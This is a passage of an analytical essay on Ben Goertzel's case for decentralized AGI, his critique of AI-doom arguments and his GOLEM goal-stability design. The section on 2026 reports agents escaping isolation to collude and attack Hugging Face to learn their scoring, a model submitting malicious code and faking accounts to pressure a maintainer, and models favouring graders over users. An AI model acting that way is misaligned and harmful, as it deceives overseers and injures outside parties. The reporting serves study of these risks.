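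Goertzel does not think large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can become AGI by growing larger. He wants to use them as a source of knowledge for a system whose other components do the main reasoning. His team's first practical example is OmegaClaw, an agent that adds Hyperon's memory and reasoning to an LLM. Because OmegaClaw keeps a record of what it did and why, Goertzel finds talking to it more like dealing with "some weird AI dude" than with a chatbot. Early versions sometimes disabled themselves while rewriting their own code.

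His team is also trying to replace backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Developers normally train a network, freeze it and then release it. Goertzel wants networks that keep learning while people use them, and he thinks a method called predictive coding would suit them better.

### Two launches planned for 2026

Robotics & Automation News reported that the alliance presented the first alpha version of Hyperon and a test version of its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. In DefiLlama's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that existing blockchains mostly keep accounts, while AI agents need one that also handles computing, memory and disputes. ASI:Chain would divide its work among shards, each with its own method of getting computers to agree on what happened. Developers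 would write its smart contracts in MeTTa, so that a contract could reason about evidence or negotiate as well as transfer money.

The test version of ASI:Chain opened to the public on 26 November 2025, according to the announcement *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025). It was still the only version in April 2026, when BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) described developers using it to try out applications for the future main network. Goertzel told Shapira in spring 2026 that the chain would launch around the end of the year. By early December it apparently had not yet launched.

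He was also setting up a new organization, OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence). A nonprofit foundation would look after the mission and the open-source code, while a company called OpenBGI Labs would sell products built on it. Goertzel imagined customers paying perhaps $500 a month for help with research, programming or business strategy. That spring he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a call for managers, researchers and investors, that the organization to deploy all this was "not yet built". There was no sign of a launch by early December.

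Goertzel thinks OpenAI went wrong because its nonprofit side had no money and no real power over the business, and he designed OpenBGI to avoid this. He expects that if a single faction can capture an AGI, one will, and he says people should not trust any one party with it, including him. He therefore wants the foundation's control of the mission to be irrevocable. That would stop later investors from abandoning the mission, but it could also stop later members from correcting a mistake in it, the same problem his AI Nanny had.

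### Four arguments for spreading control

Goertzel believes that decentralization would make AGI safer as well as fairer. In his reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, he argued that their scenarios typically involve a single builder. An AGI that serves one company may end up pursuing profit regardless of the harm, and one that serves an army may pursue victory in the same way. If many people with different interests build and govern an AGI together, they are less likely to give it such a narrow goal.

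He also repeats the argument for openness he made with Pitt in 2012, that more people can find the faults in a public design. This works best for code that people can read. Goertzel told DefiLlama that developers can check what a MeTTa program will do before it runs, but a program that does exactly what its developers specified can still be dangerous if they specified the wrong thing. Checking the program also wouldn't reveal what an LLM inside the system had learned. And finding a fault is only useful if everyone installs the correction. Nobody can recall a program that thousands of strangers have copied, whereas a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model running only on its own servers can switch the model off.

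The most cosmist argument concerns what would happen after superintelligence. Goertzel expects a decentralized network of superintelligences to become a "mindplex", more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. Yudkowsky invented the word for him, probably on the SL4 list. People can share thoughts only by talking or writing, but AIs could copy parts of their minds directly into one another. Goertzel argues that they would therefore understand each other far better than people do. He also argues that they would cooperate, because agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and keep secrets.

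Cooperation may well be more efficient for the group, but individual members won't necessarily choose it. Two fishing fleets will catch more over the years if both hold back, yet each can catch more this season by fishing heavily while the other holds back. The superintelligences might also cooperate with one another in ways that harm us, as companies in a cartel harm their customers. When Shapira asked whether a mindplex of selfish AIs would help, Goertzel agreed that its members would need to care about humans and other sentient beings, and he later said that a mindplex could be malevolent. So a mindplex would protect us only if builders had already worked out how to give AIs good values.

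Goertzel's last argument is that the alternatives to decentralized AGI are worse. He is most worried about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will still be able to use these systems for their own ends. He thinks the realistic possibilities are that many groups in every country have AGIs or that Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each control one. In the second case, competition might force each AGI to modify itself faster than its rivals. A wise and democratic world government would be better than either, but he regards it as science fiction.

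This argument is more persuasive than the one about the mindplex, because it doesn't depend on what superintelligences will want. But it leaves out other possibilities, such as a few companies under strict public supervision, or an agreement among governments that falls short of a world government. It also assumes that decentralization would prevent the three presidents from having AGIs of their own, but they could download the open-source code and run it on far more computers than most groups can afford.

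### One bad actor among a hundred

"Decentralized AGI" can mean one system that many people govern together, or many systems that each do what their owners want, and which one is built greatly affects the risk. Goertzel's argument that many stakeholders dilute narrow goals is about a shared system, while his comparison of a varied population of groups with three presidents is about separate systems.

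Take an example with invented numbers. A hundred groups have powerful AGIs, and each group has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. If one bad actor is enough, everyone is safe only if all 100 groups behave well. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the risk of disaster is about 63 percent. If a disaster needs a majority, at least 51 groups must go wrong at once, and the risk is less than 1 in 10⁷³. Two changes to the assumptions also make a big difference:

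| Assumption | If one group is enough | If a majority is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The groups fail independently | 63% | practically zero |
| The other groups stop nine out of ten attempts | 10% | practically zero |
| All the groups share one flaw, which has a 1% chance of causing disaster | 1% | 1% |

If everyone runs copies of the same software, the copies could realistically share a flaw. That would make the safest arrangement in the table much less safe, because a majority offers no protection when all its members fail together.

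A single group is enough to cause some harms, such as an engineered disease. If somebody uses an AGI to design a deadly virus and releases it, the other 99 groups' good behavior doesn't help unless they can contain the outbreak. One group could also be enough in a hard takeoff, because the first system to improve itself rapidly could overpower the rest. Changing the goals of a jointly governed AGI, or using it to impose a dictatorship, would take a majority. Having many stakeholders would be excellent protection against that, provided that no small group holds most of the votes. Extinction seems more likely to come from the harms that a single group can cause, and the dilution of goals that Goertzel describes protects least against those.

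If only the three presidents had AGIs, each would need about a 28 percent chance of causing disaster to produce the same 63 percent risk, so Goertzel would have to believe they are that dangerous. Someone might believe this, especially if there were an arms race. But if the hundred groups had AGIs as well, the total risk would rise to about 87 percent, unless the groups made the presidents less dangerous or helped defend people against them.

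Recent cyberattacks give some idea of what happens when many people have access to capable AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

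These attacks confirm that some people will misuse open models, and that a single group can do damage without anybody else's agreement. They also suggest that defenders can stop most such attacks, as in the second row of the table. The illegal resales show that companies can't completely prevent misuse by keeping a model to themselves. But people usually survive a successful hack and can repair the damage, which might not be true of an engineered disease that defenders failed to stop.

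### Where is the balance of power?

Shapira liked the idea of spreading power around but could not see how it would work. He asked what would create a balance if many people had access to superhuman AI. Goertzel answered with the mindplex. Shapira then asked whether one of these AIs would probably go rogue and try to conquer the others. Goertzel suspected that this was more likely before superintelligence than after, and added that nobody can know what a society of superintelligences would be like.

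In this answer, the period that worries Goertzel most comes before the mindplex exists. People would then have to rely on a balance among AGIs whose owners distrust one another, and he doesn't describe what would maintain it. Some owners would have far more computing power than others. He also expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within about 6 to 12 months, mostly by rewriting its own software. At that speed, a group that started two months ahead of its rivals might soon be able to defeat all of them together.

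Goertzel could reply that a group with a small lead would be even more dangerous if nobody else had an AGI. That is true, and a good reason to want capable defenders, but defenders don't need to publish everything an attacker could use. A hospital network can use AI to find weaknesses in its own computers without publishing them.

### Which kind of acceleration?

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", want technology, including AI, to advance as quickly as possible. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, prefers "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, so that these stay ahead of dangerous ones.

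Goertzel told Shapira that he was "more d/acc than e/acc". He thinks faster progress towards the right sort of AGI would reduce suffering and existential risk, but faster progress of the wrong sort would be harmful. He added that something can be decentralized and still be bad.

Shapira tested this by asking whether he would turn a dial that sped up all AI progress. Goertzel first asked for a better dial, because he thought so much depended on who was building the AI. Shapira explained that the dial would halve the time until everyone's next breakthrough, and Goertzel said he would turn it: "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." By "these guys" he meant the big technology companies and the Chinese government.

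That answer sounds more like e/acc, and it works less well than Goertzel suggests even if he is ahead. If he would otherwise finish in 24 months and his closest rival in 36, doubling everyone's speed would cut those times to 12 and 18 months. He would still finish first, but his lead would shrink from a year to six months, leaving him less time to make sure his AGI was beneficial before a less careful one arrived. If he is behind, speeding everyone up only brings forward the AGIs he fears. His willingness to do it therefore depends on his belief that he will win.

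### Can Goertzel get there first?

Goertzel has a financial interest in persuading people that he can. He runs SingularityNET, is chief executive of the ASI Alliance, and is seeking investors for OpenBGI. He told Shapira that if customers paid for OpenBGI's services in dollars, the system would convert the money into ASI tokens, which would create large demand for them. ASI tokens were worth a total of $541 million when the two men spoke. In 2024 the alliance had expected a value of about $7.5 billion, though that figure included tokens it had yet to release. Goertzel's belief in decentralized AI is older than any of these tokens, but investors still have reason to look for evidence of progress from other sources.

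In his OpenBGI essay, Goertzel wrote that human-level AGI might arrive in as little as 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take 36 to 48. He also argued that his larger rivals had little room left to progress, because ten times as much computing power now produced only about a twofold improvement on tests, and not in the kinds of generalization that AGI researchers care about. He cited no data for this claim.

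OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, makes the argument much harder to accept. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived, and the AGI Society, a research organization that Goertzel leads, compared the evidence with researchers' proposed tests. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on a test of computer use.

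Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are even more relevant, because the test measures how well a system learns something unfamiliar. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the goals and rules of each new environment by exploring. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96 percent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human.

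The gap between the two scores partly supports Goertzel, who has long complained that LLMs have poor memories. But OpenAI supplied the missing memory without Hyperon. OpenAI also reported that its stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and that Astra had then formalized and verified the proof.

None of this settles whether Astra is an AGI. The AGI Society points out that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that neither executive had given a definition. ARC-AGI-3's creators also warn that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Goertzel can therefore reasonably say that the race is still open, but it is much harder to argue that he is ahead, because Hyperon has no comparable results. He said that OmegaClaw's advantages don't necessarily show up on benchmarks, and compared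 this with ChatGPT, which impressed people at first without leading any benchmark. But by his own account ChatGPT was second or third on many benchmarks, and anybody could try it.

Goertzel also acknowledges that his project needs far more computing power and more people. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. Instead he hopes to attract volunteers, as the free operating system Linux did, and to use the spare capacity of people's phones and laptops. Mafrur found in 2025 that decentralized networks could not come close to the big companies' computing power and lost time coordinating their scattered machines. The comparison with Linux is also limited, because its volunteers were rebuilding a kind of operating system that already worked, while nobody yet knows whether Hyperon's design can produce an AGI.

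He might still be right that what's missing is a better design, in which case a small team could find it first. But his software is open source, so the companies and governments he hopes to beat could copy the design as soon as he published it. With far more computers to run it on, they might well turn his human-level AGI into a superintelligence before he did.

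## 2023–2026: Goertzel's case against "everyone dies"

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with technological risks to humanity, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Goertzel did not sign it. He wanted open projects like his own to overtake the big companies, and he expected anyone who joined a pause to fall behind.

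### Against the pause

Angelica (2023), in *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4*, quotes Goertzel comparing the pause to a limit on free speech. Most people accept a ban on shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, but not on speech that might indirectly lead someone to break the law. By the same standard, he would act against an AI that demonstrably turned its users into murderers, but not against a technology with mixed effects and no immediate deadly threat.

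A month later, in *Don't Shut Down AI Development*, Goertzel (2023) based this standard on the "proactionary principle" of the philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement. More held that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count the restriction's drawbacks and the benefits people would lose, and that restrictions should be in proportion to the probability and size of the harm. Goertzel thought the risks of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control raised in the letter fell far short of an emergency that called for "bringing progress to a standstill".

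In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that its letter did not call for stopping all AI research or withdrawing any product already on sale. More's principle also doesn't settle the question, because applying it requires estimating how likely the harm is. Goertzel wrote that it was very hard to weigh AGI's risks against its benefits objectively.

Goertzel relied mostly on the claim that LLMs could never become AGI. He thought they lacked real inventiveness, handled unfamiliar situations badly and could not sustain a long chain of original reasoning. An LLM trained on music up to 1900, he wrote, might combine Mozart with West African rhythms but would never produce music like Duke Ellington's.

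The point about reasoning has not held up well. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Goertzel has a partial answer, since he told Shapira that developers now surround LLMs with memory, code interpreters and proof checkers, so the whole system is more than an LLM. But if so, his 2023 argument gave little reason for reassurance, because companies added those parts within three years and kept the LLM at the center.

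Goertzel also weighed the deaths that a delay could cause. About 130,000 people die every day from diseases related to aging, and he thought that even a slightly superhuman AGI could save many of them. Over six months, that comes to roughly 24 million deaths. If a pause delayed a complete cure by six months, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 0.3 percentage points to save more lives than were lost, counting only the eight billion or so people now alive. That is a small reduction, though nobody could show that a six-month pause would achieve it. The deaths count against the pause only if it would have delayed AGI, which Goertzel doubted because he thought LLMs were not the way to get there.

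His practical objection was that China would not slow down. He quoted the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who predicted that a moratorium would hide the research from the public and leave the most powerful AI with "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers". No major laboratory paused, so the prediction remains untested.

### Safety by proof

Other researchers looked for a way to guarantee that powerful AI would be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed a family of methods with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of the effects an AI may have on it, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will stay within the specification. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Goertzel's friend Steve Omohundro.

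People kept sending the paper to Goertzel, who responded on 21 May 2024 with an essay called *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. He had doubted in 2010 that anyone could prove an AGI safe, and he now considered the idea itself potentially dangerous as well.

Two years later Goertzel told Shapira that researchers can write down an AGI design in formal terms, but that proving what a machine will do to people also requires a formal model of the human world, and nobody has a workable one. Omohundro had suggested replacing the world's software with verified software, so that a narrow AI could check that no rogue AI was forming. Goertzel called this a very good idea for many reasons but doubted that it would guarantee anything about rogue AGI. According to Blockchain News, he had also raised practical doubts with Omohundro about building such infrastructure on decentralized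 networks.

These are good reasons not to rely on a proof alone, but proofs are still useful because verified software can block many kinds of attack even if the verification leaves something out. The concept becomes dangerous if people trust a proof too much, or if governments forbid everything that lacks one.

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, are not asking for a proof either. On the book's website, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they answer "No" and add that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. They mention an attack on computer memory in which a program disturbs a cell it cannot write to by rapidly changing the cells on either side. A proof based on the circuit diagram would have ruled this out. So Goertzel and Yudkowsky now largely agree on the question that divided Goertzel from SIAI's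 supporters in 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop because they think disaster is the expected result, and they compare humanity to passengers in a car heading for a cliff.

### What the book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with techniques and knowledge anything like today's, a condition their book's title omits. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals by hand but adjust a huge network of numbers until its behavior scores well. The preferences that form inside it may match the score only loosely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who love ice cream. They add that engineers can correct such mistakes only while the AI is too weak to resist, so their fixes must work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

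In his October 2025 reply, Goertzel accused the two men of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible". A commenter pointed out that the book makes this claim only about systems built with something like current technology. Goertzel also described their case as a leap from "we can't rule it out" to "it will almost certainly happen", and again rejected the old argument about minds picked at random. But he said little about the book's main argument, which is about how companies train AI.

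This is odd, because Goertzel could accept much of that argument. He thinks LLMs are the wrong foundation for AGI and that a system whose only aim is to predict the next word or raise profits is less likely to be good for people. He could say the book is right about the big companies' methods but Hyperon is an exception. He would then have to explain why Hyperon doesn't have the same problem, since it also contains trained networks and its builders have the same limited understanding of minds as everyone else.

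The AI company Mechanize answered the argument about training more directly, in a critique that the LessWrong user S.K. reposted with objections. Mechanize observed that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold none of what the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. It concluded that training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, for example, will probably think so too. S.K. replied that people who grow up where everyone condemns sex outside marriage have it anyway.

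Both are right about people, but S.K.'s objection is more worrying for AI. Upbringing shapes what we believe, but we sometimes act against it when we have a strong motive and a good opportunity. A superintelligence would have opportunities that no AI had during its training.

Mechanize also doubts that engineers will get only one try. It expects AIs to pass through many intermediate levels of power at which, like Microsoft, they are too strong to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. It thinks engineers will find and fix faults along the way. This argument is of little use to Goertzel, because he expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within 6 to 12 months, which would leave very little time to find faults.

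### More than optimization

Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky's deepest mistake is to treat intelligence as pure optimization, the skill of steering the world towards a goal, apart from the body, experience and social contact that shape real minds. He prefers the "open-ended intelligence" of his friend David Weinbaum, in which an intelligent system is driven both to maintain itself as a distinct individual and to grow beyond what it was. Goertzel argues that an AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence would naturally tend towards complexity and nuance. He writes that a machine could understand the universe deeply and still pursue one stupid goal, but that there is no rational reason to think this likely.

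Shapira took the opposite view, arguing that AIs keep getting better at achieving goals and that, since we all live on "the same game board", one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game in the playground, but that this hardly sums up his life.

When Shapira asked him to define intelligence, Goertzel mentioned a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which they write as

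Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V is the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. On this definition, an agent is intelligent if it earns high rewards in many environments, especially simple ones. The definition doesn't restrict what the rewards are for, so an agent gets the same credit for learning to poison patients as for learning to cure them.

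Goertzel sees no contradiction between this definition and Weinbaum's, because a system that maintains itself and grows will achieve many difficult goals along the way. That concedes most of what Shapira's argument needs, since a superintelligence could be extremely good at achieving its goals without caring much about winning. Goertzel's daughter is safe in the playground because her father loves her, whatever he thinks about games, and Weinbaum's account doesn't include kindness. An expanding empire also preserves itself and outgrows its old form.

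Goertzel had described the alternative himself in 2023. People who build a house don't hate the ants on the plot, he wrote, but they don't move them one by one either. He added that many people try to keep insect species from dying out and set aside wilderness for animals. If a superintelligence treated us like that, humanity would survive, but a great many people might die.

### Mind children

Goertzel's second reply is that real AGIs will come out of human culture. He calls them our "mind children" and expects their builders to start them off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. He thinks their character will depend on how they are designed, who owns them, and what work they do early on, all of which we can influence. In his view, an AGI that first works in hospitals and schools should turn out better than one that first works in an army.

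Goertzel told Shapira that it is not very hard to raise a loving child, and that his own three adult children are "pretty nice people". Shapira objected that much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is innate, and said AGI designers would need to build it in too, with compassion among the system's top goals.

The comparison with children leaves out the hardest part, designing a brain that can love, which parents don't have to do. In 2023 Goertzel wrote that human empathy has deep roots in our biology that engineers will find hard to reproduce on anything like current hardware. He hoped instead to produce empathy by building machines that simulate other minds and notice how those minds resemble their own. But torturers and con artists also understand their victims' minds, so the ability to simulate someone does not by itself produce concern for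 them.

Resembling us would not make an AI safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases they think reveal "alien drives", including chatbots that blackmailed people in tests, flattered users into delusions, or praised Hitler. Mechanize answers that all these behaviors are distinctly human. S.K. replies that making AI safe might then be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. A superintelligence with an ordinary human character would have far more power than any dictator has had, and we would have to hope it had picked up the better parts of our culture.

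Goertzel nevertheless told Shapira that building a compassionate AGI should be no harder than other major engineering achievements, such as a laptop or a bridge. Bridge engineers, however, can draw on experience from thousands of existing bridges, and AGI developers have no comparable record. When Goertzel made the comparison, his team had not yet added its compassionate goal system to OmegaClaw, but planned to do so by the end of the summer. The agents it was running sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted and did the wrong thing.

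### Fear and the small elite

Goertzel considers the book harmful as well as mistaken. He fears that frightening people will either drive AGI research underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous, or produce regulations that give control to a small elite. He also thinks the book distracts people from what may happen before superintelligence. If automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, and poor countries can't afford to support the unemployed, he expects terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He thinks an AGI developing in such a world would probably turn out badly.

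Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that stops everyone, including any elite, from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. Goertzel's warning therefore applies to what might happen if their policy failed, for example if governments banned open research but exempted their own armies. That is a serious possibility, because states have often kept weapons that they deny to others. But an agreement without exemptions would reduce the danger he describes, and he dismisses such an agreement mainly because he thinks halting development is nearly impossible.

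OpenAI and its rivals gained the concentrated power that worries Goertzel because they had money, computers and a product that people wanted, not because people feared AI. Most of this happened while governments left them alone. A small elite may control AGI even if nobody is frightened enough to regulate AI.

### The orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky and Bostrom long ago answered the hope that a superintelligence will be kind by pointing to the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The name comes from geometry. If we plot intelligence on one axis and goals on another at right angles to it, a mind's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other. Goertzel told Shapira that he considered the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". Shapira then separated three claims that people often run together:

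1. *Such minds are possible.* Among all the AI programs that could exist, at least one is extremely intelligent and has terrible values.
2. *Such minds are common.* A large share of the extremely intelligent programs have terrible values.
3. *We will build one.*

Goertzel said that such minds were probably possible. He was less sure whether they were common, and he thought the only question worth caring about was what people will build.

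Each claim needs different evidence. A single example would show that such minds are possible. To say how common they are, we must first decide how much weight to give each program, because there are infinitely many. We couldn't predict from either result what a particular company will produce. Similarly, a tall man can weigh very little, though most tall men don't, and a doctor who knows how a man eats can predict his weight much better than someone who only knows what is possible.

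Goertzel is right that the orthogonality thesis alone gives us no reason to expect disaster, but he is wrong to call it irrelevant. If superintelligent minds with terrible values were impossible, we could stop worrying that someone would build one. Bostrom claims only that such minds are possible in principle, and that is enough to make the thesis relevant. Using it would be dishonest only if it were presented as proof that AI will kill us. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a separate argument, about training, for the claim that we will build such a mind.

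Goertzel's own fears also depend on the thesis. He asked Shapira to imagine two systems, each one and a half times as intelligent as the cleverest human. One is warm and aims to help everybody, while the other exists to help one country dominate the rest, "blowing them up if necessary". He thought common sense was enough to tell which was more likely to grow into a good superintelligence. But if intelligence reliably brought compassion, both systems would become compassionate, and it would hardly matter who built AGI first.

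Goertzel said it "could well be" that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but he admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. He had produced a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI of the right design would probably stay compassionate, but he did not have even a plausible story for how a nasty one would become kind.

Goertzel pictured compassionate values as a basin, like a valley a ball rolls into. He thought an AGI that starts inside the basin should settle at the bottom, and he saw no sense in starting one near the rim to see what would happen. When Shapira described a laboratory with no selfish motives that simply pushed its AI past every benchmark, Goertzel said this would not make him very happy.

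This makes his optimism much more conditional than his essays suggest. He thinks AGI will probably go well if its builders put compassion at its core, and he told Shapira that the mainstream AI industry isn't doing that. That industry is far ahead of him. Someone who agreed with Goertzel on everything except his belief that he will build AGI first would have good reason to be alarmed.

### Mammals and language models

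In his reply to the book, Goertzel offered evidence that intelligence and values go together in practice. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more warmth and compassion. Humans are more intelligent still and feel compassion for a wider range of creatures.

The pattern is real but has another explanation. Mammals nurse their young and many live in groups, so natural selection favored animals that cared for their offspring and got along with their companions. Group life may also have favored intelligence. In that case, compassion and intelligence rose together because both were useful to social animals, and an AI that became intelligent in some other way would not necessarily become compassionate. Octopuses, which are intelligent but live mostly alone and sometimes eat one another, fit this explanation better than Goertzel's.

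The evidence from humans is also mixed. Intelligence lets us feel for distant strangers and endangered whales, but it has also let us build factory farms and nuclear weapons. Goertzel's earlier view, from 2023, is easier to defend. He called compassion "distinct from intellect", though connected with it, and did not expect it to appear automatically in every AGI.

His other evidence is that developers can meaningfully influence how LLMs behave by training them, which he takes as a hint that machines can learn values. Mechanize similarly observes that LLMs became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This evidence is encouraging, but it weakens Goertzel's claim that values depend on intelligence. If developers can make the same model polite or abusive by training it differently, its values depend largely on the training.

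Yudkowsky and Soares don't think we can learn much from a chatbot's friendly behavior, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Mechanize compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. It argues that we should believe the kindness is real unless we have specific evidence of a plot. This would be a good reply if nobody had examined what lies behind the friendly behavior, but several groups did so in 2026.

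### How AI models behaved in 2026

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader over the users or developers.

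Goertzel might say he predicted this result, since he has long criticized systems that only maximize rewards. But it also casts doubt on his plan to raise AGIs by teaching them, because they too might learn only to please whoever rewards them.

A larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. These agents cooperated, as Goertzel expects advanced AIs to do, but at the expense of a company outside their group.

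*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a case that bears even more closely on empathy. During a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

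Goertzel's account of empathy depends on a link between understanding that an action will hurt someone and not wanting to do it. Mythos 5 had that understanding, but it made no measurable difference to what the model did. The setting was unusual. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off, but Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

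Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which contradicts the claim that AI must behave worse with each generation. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. To find out how much this suspicion mattered, researchers would need scenarios that the models can't recognize as tests.

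All three cases involve systems short of superintelligence, and Goertzel would add that none has the kind of mind he wants to build. The cases can't show what Hyperon would do, but they count against his use of LLMs as evidence that values improve with intelligence. These models were very capable, yet their conduct seems to have depended more on how developers had trained them and what the models stood to gain than on their intelligence.

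### "π percent"

When Shapira asked for the probability of doom, Goertzel said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it. If he had to pick a number, he said, it would be "π percent", because pi is "a very nice number". He would not say whether civilization had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, with or without AGI, but he thought 0.0001 percent felt wrong because nuclear weapons already exist and he didn't fully trust some of the people who control them.

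Shapira explained that the number matters because even a very dangerous AGI might be worth a try if the world will probably destroy itself without one, whereas we can be careful if we will probably get through the century anyway. Goertzel replied that he didn't know how to put a believable number on such things. He had said earlier that working out the risk of a nuclear war that killed everyone would not change anything he did.

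But he does act on a view about these risks. He believes that beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can stop humanity from wiping itself out, and he told Shapira that he would speed up everyone's AI research if he could. That makes sense only if waiting is more dangerous than hurrying. Suppose that AGI is four years away and that the world has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself in each year without it. Doubling the speed of research would bring AGI two years sooner and avoid about 0.2 percentage points of risk. If the faster pace raised the risk from AGI itself from π percent to more than about 3.34 percent, the slower pace would be safer.

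The comparison gets worse for Goertzel given his own view that the riskiest stage is between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He told Shapira that a well-made AGI should not upgrade itself at the maximum possible speed. Doubling the speed of everyone's research would probably also shorten this stage, leaving people three to six months to get through it instead of the six to twelve he now expects.

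## 2010–2026: whether a self-modifying AGI would keep good values

Goertzel's optimism about a compassionate AGI depends on its staying compassionate while it rewrites its own code, perhaps thousands of times. He has worked on this problem since at least 2008, when he wrote a paper on "goal drift". Goertzel (2008) warned his blog readers that the paper used the language of mathematics but proved nothing. By 2026 he had an argument that convinced him that superintelligences would stay compassionate, but not that the first AGIs would.

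### GOLEM

Goertzel (2010), in *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?*, divided the task of building a reliably beneficial AGI into two problems: working out how to express the goal of doing good, and building a "steadfast" AGI, one that keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. The title comes from a Chinese friend, who told him that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals, a role that Goertzel realized his design already included.

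In the same post, Goertzel quoted Yudkowsky's description of the proof he wanted. The proof would cover whether the AI kept its goal as it modified itself, not whether the outcome in the physical world was good, which largely supports the LessWrong reader's account. Goertzel therefore knew about this more modest aim in March 2010, but in October he criticized SIAI's supporters for demanding a "provably non-dangerous AGI".

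He called his design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. Developers could build it around OpenCog or another AGI system. Its main parts are:

- an Operating Program, which controls what the AGI currently does
- a Searcher, which looks for better programs
- a Predictor, which estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to each possible future
- a Goal Evaluator, the "Chinese parent", which scores each future by how well it fulfills the goal
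- a Historical Repository, which stores what the AGI has done and observed
- a Tester, which checks how well a candidate Predictor would have predicted the past
- a Metaprogram, which runs the process and decides what to adopt

To evaluate a new Operating Program, GOLEM multiplies each possible future's score by its probability and adds the results. It adopts the program with the highest total. The goal includes preserving GOLEM's structure, so a program that seemed likely to tamper with the Goal Evaluator would score badly.

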